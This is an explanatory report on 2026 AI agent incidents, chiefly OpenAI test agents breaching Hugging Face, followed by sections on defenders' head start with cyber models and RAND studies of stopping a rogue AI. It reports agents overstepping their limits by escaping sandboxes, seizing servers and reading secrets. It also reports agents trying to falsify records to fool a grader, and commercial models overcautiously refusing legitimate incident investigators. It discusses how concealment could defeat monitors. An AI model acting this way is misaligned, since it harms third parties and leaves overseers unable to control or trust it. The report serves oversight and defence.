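Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and several matching signals revealed the attack. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, more than two days after its servers first leaked credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

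When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it already knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI system. The signs were thousands of small actions spread across many short-lived computing environments. Staff first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and did in hours work that would usually take days.

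Hugging Face still did not know whose agents these were. It suspected either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely available model that had no rules, and it reported the attack to the police.

After learning of the attack from this disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI discovered its own role three days later, almost by accident. While investigating a break-in on its own servers, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used the same ones. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation, so it might have identified the culprit without OpenAI's help. OpenAI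 publicly acknowledged its responsibility on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises how much the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions none |
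| 27 June | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages and probing the network | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a server failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity by accounts linked to the rebuilt server | Staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours later |

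On 26 May, agents in a separate training run had also used exposed Hugging Face keys to create a repository on the site, more than six weeks before the main attack. After the server failure in July, the managers responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had been using a message board, or why it mattered. They fixed the server, and the agents were exchanging messages on it again within two days after testing resumed.

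### What stopped the attack

The attack began to weaken before Hugging Face cut it off. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but do not know which. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the number of attacker actions Hugging Face could reconstruct fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. The remaining agents still copied the private source code, almost a day after the others had stopped.

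The break-in at OpenAI continued after Hugging Face's systems were closed. On 19 July agents from a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the shared server. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, but staff did not begin to shut down the test until 17:37. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI then removed the accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July it found another copy still in use.

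Even if Hugging Face had not intervened, the attack would probably have faded. The agents were looking for information about a grader that did not exist, and each had a limited computing budget. The second coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing the attack once other agents reported that Hugging Face had no connection to the test. But the events of 19 July show that new agents could continue a break-in after the original ones had stopped, so the danger would have lasted as long as OpenAI kept starting new tests.

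Agents with a different goal could have done far more harm with the same access. Developers worldwide download models from Hugging Face, and an attacker who controlled its systems might have tried to spread malicious software through those models. Hugging Face checked its public models and its own software and found no tampering.

OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time by switching off its own computers, because the agents ran on them throughout. Its report does not describe any attempt by the agents to copy their model elsewhere. If they had succeeded in copying it, OpenAI would have lost its simplest defence and faced something closer to the emergency that the research organisation RAND has simulated.

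### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic also lost control of its agents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case. The public heard of some of these break-ins up to three months after they happened, whereas OpenAI took ten days to announce its part in the Hugging Face attack.

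The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so OpenAI's training cannot be the whole explanation. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said incidents involving the institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, and that its Astra model had not taken part. But the model that regained control of OpenAI's server on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra.

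These cases all came from safety testing. A company can only find out whether a model can hack by letting it try, usually with some safeguards off. Companies need this test more as models become more capable, but a mistake can also do more harm.

### New rules and paused training

OpenAI's new rules mainly address slow human responses. Automated monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions in much more of the company's research, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule would have required them to stop the test on 27 June, because the alert was genuine. A one-hour limit on 19 July would have stopped the agents before they read the 956 secrets.

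OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for, and a future model's reasoning might not reveal its plans so clearly.

In these transcripts, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in doing so in small experiments. They were trying to deceive a grader they imagined and did not alter their written reasoning, which is why the investigators could reconstruct so much of what happened.

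OpenAI found that running agents with the instructions and software of its commercial products could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure. This is reassuring for customers, but less so for research, where companies often run models without these protections.

On 25 July the company also halted all training and use of the research model and everything derived from it. In August it paused one type of training for its newest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

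The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to the September escape, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

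OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Giving up a release is expensive, which suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so shelving a product would not have prevented the attack.

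### Ordinary security, or luck

One could see the outcome as a success for ordinary security. Hugging Face and OpenAI ended the attack by cancelling credentials, fixing flaws, rebuilding servers and switching off the test, which are familiar measures. The agents were skilled hackers but far from superintelligent. They misunderstood their test, overloaded a server they depended on, and left tens of thousands of messages where investigators could find them. Hugging Face's use of AI also shows that the technology can make defenders faster too.

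The dates suggest that OpenAI was slow to act. An agent posted the first known request for help on OpenAI's server on 12 May, but OpenAI did not shut down the test until 68 days later. By then staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over a server. The alert that led to the shutdown came from the separate break-in at OpenAI, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. It was lucky that so many agents suddenly stopped on 12 July, and that the group was only trying to pass a test.

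On balance, the defence was late and partly lucky. Most of the delay at OpenAI came after its tools or staff had already noticed something wrong. This is partly good news, because a company can make its staff respond faster without a scientific breakthrough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the three outside investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning, and possibly the last one.

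That could happen if agents learned to avoid detection. OpenAI now plans to penalise more kinds of unsafe behaviour during training, but it can penalise only what its monitors detect. Agents that coordinate secretly would keep their reward, so training could favour concealment without anyone intending it. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning, which may help keep that reasoning honest. If the reasoning became misleading, the new monitoring would lose much of its value.

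## Holding back the strongest cyber models so that defenders can patch first

A model that can break into computers can also help protect them, because software developers can repair the flaws it finds if they hear about them early enough. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restricted the hacking abilities of their strongest models and offered them first to people who protect widely used software. This protection is temporary, because somebody else will eventually build an equally good model and let anyone use it.

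### Who got access

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They would use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 organisations took part at first. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

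That is still a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need such tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes a compromise the company offered in August. Business customers can have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results, but they cannot use the model directly.

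OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra widely on 3 September but blocked its advanced hacking abilities for most users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Access to these abilities went first to a small group of testers, then to members of Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of OpenAI's access programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and Ukraine's digital ministry among the bodies that already use its cyber models or tools.

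Releasing a model with an ability blocked is riskier than withholding the model, because users can try to trick it into helping. In OpenAI's tests of such tricks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also runs filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

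The same filters also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its limits will stop some legitimate security work. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue leaves them worse equipped than attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed.

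### How well the models attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One requires a 32-step attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges.

A model can retry failed steps freely on AISI's range, because the range has no active defenders to investigate alerts or lock the intruder out. If a single failure ended the attempt, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, a model that succeeded at each step 98 per cent of the time would complete all 32 steps in only about half its attempts (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). Hugging Face's staff did lock out OpenAI's agents in July, although they needed more than two days. The AISI result is therefore good evidence that a model could take over an unmonitored network, but weaker evidence that it could take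 over one with an alert security team.

AISI also estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one.

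Astra has been tested on real software as well as simulations. In an expert-led assessment, it built an attack on a well-protected browser that could run commands on the computer itself once the browser opened a single file. In another test, which used 20 recently published flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, Astra found and exploited two other flaws that nobody had reported.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's experience is some evidence against him. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. If Schneier is right, the defenders' head start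 was smaller than it looked, because attackers could already find many of the same flaws with public models.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's update does not give the total number of flaws the partners had repaired.

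Much better figures exist for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with its models, paid outside security firms to check some of the findings, and reported flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the number of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals in November.

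| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

Between these dates, reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. At the same rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open, even if Anthropic sent no more. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

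Four years is probably too pessimistic, because many reports do not describe a flaw that needs repair. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports without such a check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports about curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of them, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. But in a European review that used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

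VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counts 217 repairs, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats this number as the result of the whole project. The number comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, but the company's own total is 629. Between early September and November, the list gained 15 repairs while the total rose by 208. Neither number includes repairs the partners made to their own products, so 217 is too low for the whole project. Still, outsiders cannot reconcile the two counts, which supports Schneier's complaint that Anthropic expects people to take its data on trust.

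VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and concluded that the company exaggerated the danger. The number would be just as low if the head start were working and maintainers were fixing flaws before attackers learned of them.

Repairs go much faster when the person who receives the report owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI has tried to reduce the work for volunteers by sending patches with its reports. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and worked on 948 in Linux. The Vanguard USA, citing other outlets, reports that the search cost $1.2 million and that the owners patched everything it found.

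### The offence-defence balance in software

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaws, but an attacker needs only one that works against a chosen target, while a defender has to find nearly all of them. However, the defender has the source code, can test a repair on a copy, and can then send the repair to every user at almost no cost, so one afternoon's work by a maintainer can remove a flaw from millions of computers.

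Patching first helps defenders more when attackers would later find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its owner repairs 95. If an attacker has an even chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent, and the repairs have achieved very little. But an attacker with the same model will probably overlook the flaws that the owner overlooked, so the 95 repairs make the program much safer.

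There is some evidence for this overlap. Anthropic has marked about 1,650 of its findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck noted in September that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck treats this as a failure of the project, since Anthropic waited too long. The earlier patches also suggest that separate searches often find the same flaws, which must be true for a head start to help defenders.

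However, a stronger model will find flaws that the previous one missed. The 81 flaws in Firefox turned up about half a year after Mozilla's big repair, although some may be in code written since then. Defenders therefore need early access to each new generation of models, and maintainers get another wave of reports each time.

Some break-ins do not require a software flaw. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using access keys that users had left exposed, and no patch prevents that. Restricting customers' access to the models would not have stopped the agents either, because they attacked during OpenAI's own tests.

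### What stays exposed when the head start ends

How long defenders have to patch depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with the models being held back. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can download it, change it and run it privately. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, points out that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

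If the same gap applies to Mythos Preview, its head start ended between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The head start may last longer for the hardest attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning flaws into working attacks.

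Anthropic says that a serious open-source flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, which would fit easily into four months. But that average covers only finished repairs, so it leaves out the slow ones. When Anthropic gave the figure, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported.

The totals in the table give a better estimate. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and by 2 November it knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all those patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 reports, or 61 per cent, still had no known patch more than five months later. Some reports were false alarms, and some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, but many real flaws were probably still unpatched when the head start ended.

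A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker create a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer must now add the new version to its products, and in many cases the owners must then install an update.

The next table follows a flaw that a model reports on the first day of the head start. All but the last two rows use Anthropic's average of two weeks for the patch. The installation times are assumptions, with service dates spread evenly over the year.

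| System | How the repair arrives | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service run by its developer | At once for all users | No | No |
| Browser with automatic updates | Within days | Very few | Very few |
| Factory or hospital machine serviced once a year | At the next service | 70 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Program with an overloaded maintainer | When the maintainer gets to it | Most | Many |
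| Device whose manufacturer has stopped updates | Never | All | All |

A patch can make things worse for machines that are serviced only once a year, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. They then only need to turn that flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests this skill. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, but Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on newer flaws. By convention, people who find a flaw wait about 45 days after a patch before they publish the details. A machine serviced once a year can remain unpatched for months after that.

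Owners of such machines can disconnect them from the internet or restrict who can log in, even without a patch, but they often lack the staff or money. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that cost, limited capacity and distribution problems can similarly delay existing security fixes for AI systems themselves. A longer head start would help these owners only if somebody used the time to secure their machines.

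### Biology, persuasion and physical force

AI is also improving in fields where defenders can't release a patch. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems and writing experimental procedures in chemistry and biology. A company could hold back a model that was dangerous in biology, as Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but defenders could do much less with the extra months.

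A vaccine is the nearest thing to a patch for the human body. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. Development was very fast for a vaccine, but it still took longer than the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models trail on cyber tasks. Health workers then had to inject people one at a time. Defenders would also need to know which disease to prepare for, and a researcher who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous may have no cure to publish with the warning. Better ventilation and stocks of masks would help against many diseases, but governments would need years to provide them everywhere.

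It is not even clear what repairing people's vulnerability to persuasion would involve. People can learn to recognise a particular trick, but they have to remain open to good arguments, and a skilled persuader can use that openness. Institutions can check what people do after being persuaded. Mythos Preview helped one bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Banks can delay and verify payments, but there is no similar check on how people vote or whom they trust.

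Protection against physical force has to be built separately in each place. An engineer who discovers that small drones could disable a power station has to shield it and then start again at the next one, with new materials and another crew.

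## RAND's study of emergency measures against an AI already loose

If OpenAI's agents had copied themselves onto thousands of other people's machines in July, switching off the company's own computers would not have stopped them, and someone would have had to consider much more drastic measures. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that in discussions of such a case "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026). In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three of these options: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and programs that hunt other programs. He concluded that none is likely to be reliable.

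### The emergency and the rules

Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that the authorities already know it threatens both the US government and people everywhere. The AI he imagines is far more capable than OpenAI's agents were. It can act through machines as well as computers and keep itself going without human maintenance, abilities he takes from an earlier RAND study of human extinction.

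He considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, because a government in such an emergency would have no time to negotiate with dozens of others. He left out missile strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. He also left out more local steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre or separating networks from one another, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He thinks these probably belong in a full strategy.

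### Nuclear explosions in space

Radiation from a nuclear explosion high above the ground knocks electrons out of air molecules, and as the electrons curve through the Earth's magnetic field they give off an extremely strong radio pulse. Wires and circuits pick up the pulse as an aerial would. The field on the ground can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, and a bigger bomb does not raise it much further. In a piece of wire one centimetre long, that produces:

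50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts

This could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth, which leaves 50 volts in the same wire, and most modern electronics have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large data centres, the most likely targets, are well shielded just because of how companies build them. He sees no way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The United States did that in 1962, with a large bomb 400 km above the Pacific. Street lights failed in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away, but this is little help in predicting the damage to a modern data centre.

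The strongest fields also cover a fairly small area. The bomb has to explode less than about 100 km up, and although the pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometres, the field exceeds three quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000, an area the size of Iceland. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If the government needed a strong field over a tenth of it, the calculation would be:

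0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The United States has more than 150 warheads, but it would need suitable designs and enough missiles to carry them to the right places. It also could not set them all off at once, because each explosion leaves the air electrically charged, and the air needs an unknown time to recover before the next bomb can produce a full pulse. An AI that survived the first few explosions would therefore have some time to react.

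The tenth is only an illustration. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering all the world's land 1,500. Hitting a short list of known data centres would take far fewer, but a government that knew which ones to hit could try cutting their power instead. Nuclear pulses therefore make most sense when nobody knows where the AI is, which is also when the government would need the most of them.

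Even if the pulses worked, they would have to hurt the AI more than they hurt people. A slower part of the same pulse can wreck power grids. If the AI had shielded robots or stored copies of itself, it might recover while people were still without electricity, telephones and the computers they needed to fight it.

The other nuclear powers would also see American warheads heading for their territory, which Vermeer notes would look exactly like a first strike. They might retaliate before anyone could explain. The United States could warn them beforehand, but Russia and China would then have to believe a story about a rogue AI that a government planning a real first strike might also tell. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all his conditions would hold at once, and this seems right.

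### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep existing copies from working together, but it would not destroy the AI. The internet has no main switch because the engineers who built it wanted it to survive the loss of any part. Vermeer therefore looked for other ways to shut it down, through its data routing, its system for naming sites and its cables.

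Routing depends on thousands of separately run networks that constantly announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If all the big backbone companies withdrew their announcements simultaneously, most of the internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a definitive list of these companies, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would also treat the sudden change as a fault and try to reverse it. A newer security scheme for routing has a more central weak point, because it relies on certificates that depend on five regional registries. Whoever controlled the certificates could cancel them, but few networks use the scheme yet. An AI that already controlled many machines might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

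The domain name system, which looks up the numerical address when somebody types a website's name, looks easier for the United States to attack. Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the system. They are run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would start to fail only about a day after an attack. The main weakness of the plan is that a program can keep a list of numerical addresses and carry on without the names, while its human opponents can no longer find one another's websites.

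The internet's physical connections have some bottlenecks. By one estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic in 2016 passed through a group of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, and some important groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. That would still leave well over a thousand smaller exchange points, satellites, domestic lines and the private cables of large technology companies. To disconnect everything, thousands of people would have to pull out cables at hundreds of sites around the world, and Vermeer considers this physically impossible in the time available.

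A partial shutdown would hinder copying much more than coordination. Suppose the AI's model is a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time to copy it depends on the speed of the connection:

| Connection | Time to copy the model | Time to send a 10-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Almost none |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
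| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Less than a tenth of a second |

If people managed to limit the AI to slow connections, they might delay its spread for months. But the copies already running could still exchange plans, as OpenAI's agents did in July with short text messages. Banks, factories and emergency services would lose connections they depend on, and people would have to find and remove every copy without the internet.

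### Programs that hunt other programs

Vermeer considers two kinds of counter-AI program. His colleague Edward Geist suggested the simpler kind, "digital vermin". These would break into computers, multiply and fill them with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less computing power. The vermin would have to keep changing themselves to stop the AI from wiping them out. Ideally they would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats it as optional, since the AI might find it first. While the vermin ran on a hospital's computers, the hospital could not use those computers either.

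The other kind is a "hunter/killer AI", which would track down copies of the rogue and delete them. It has to be strong enough to win and still be under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it can't be both. If a person must approve each step, the hunter will lose to an opponent that doesn't wait for approval. If the hunter can choose its own targets, rewrite its own code and enter any computer, it may keep up, but then it has most of the abilities that made the rogue dangerous. Another AI could supervise it, but every restriction the supervisor enforced would slow it down again.

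The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal computing power from one defended machine after another. The hunter's advantage might make up for the restrictions on it, provided that more computing power makes an AI correspondingly stronger.

The hunter would also have to be very thorough. Suppose the rogue occupies 100,000 machines and the hunter cleans 99 per cent of them. If the remaining 1,000 copies double in number every day, they will be back to 100,000 within a week. The hunter would therefore have to close the security holes the rogue used, or clean machines faster than the rogue could take them.

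A small, unplanned trial of the idea took place in August 2003, when an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as another worm, Blaster. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw and was programmed to remove itself in 2004. It did what its author apparently wanted, but its constant search for new machines clogged networks and caused a good deal of disruption. Welchia followed fixed instructions against a target that did not fight back, and a hunter/killer AI would have neither advantage.

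Vermeer judges counter-AI programs more likely to work than his other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Events since then have made it look easier to build a program that can hunt down a rogue AI, but no easier to keep that program under control. GPT-6 Astra has the hacking skills such a program would need, but OpenAI shelved Astra's successor for straying outside its limits. A program built from the same model as the rogue AI might even join it, much as most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the July attack.

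Vermeer also suggests combining the measures. The hunters would go first, an internet shutdown would keep the surviving copies from spreading, and nuclear pulses would remain a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would cut the hunters off from their targets, and the pulses might destroy the data centres the hunters ran on.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer's paper starts when the government already knows what it is fighting, but RAND had also tested what officials might do before they knew. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND began running in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the National Security Council committee where cabinet members agree on advice for the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts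 from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half of the game, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computers worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

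The players' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly, in case China was about to move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so wrongly blaming China might start a war with the country whose help it most needed.

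Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also made the players favour more aggressive action, which would make a wrong guess about the attacker more dangerous.

Finding out whose AI is responsible for an attack could realistically take a week. After Hugging Face cut off its attacker in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to discover that the agents were its own, even though both companies wanted to find out. A foreign government or an embarrassed company might cooperate less. The players also wanted to know whether an AI attack was an accident or someone's plan, and technical evidence might not settle that quickly either.

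They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical industries because they had nothing better. In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

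The players disagreed most openly about what to ask of the public. In the two runs that discussed it, some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed and make things worse. The players did not reach agreement in either run. Some also worried about the civil rights of people whose cars and household devices would contain a government off switch.

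An exercise like this is poor evidence about whether a response would work. In RAND's scenario, the agents had already spread everywhere by the second half, so it is not surprising that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Not all the players were experienced, either; in one run, 9 of the 12 were junior analysts and only one was a current or former official. The exercise is better evidence about what a government would wish it had prepared. In all four runs, the players wanted a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

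### Cutting the power

The most obvious measure missing from Vermeer's paper is cutting the AI's electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials currently have a quick and legal way to cut power to a US data centre running a rogue AI. They were considering a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that somebody could identify, rather than a threat to civilisation, in which officials might ignore the law.

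In the study's example, a medium-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for hacking and runs the resulting agent in rented space at a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and extorts "consulting fees" from them. It sends false records to the company running it, so that company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer of the original model cannot turn the agent off because it controls neither the adapted version nor the machines it runs on.

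Colgan and colleagues set out six steps that people might take against such a system, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

| Step | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials | The developer or a cloud company | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about |
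| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its systems |
| Force networks to disconnect the data centre | Internet companies and exchange points | They miss one connection, or the courts doubt that the order is legal |
| Cut the data centre off from the grid | The power company or the government | The site has backup power, or the AI moves to computers abroad |

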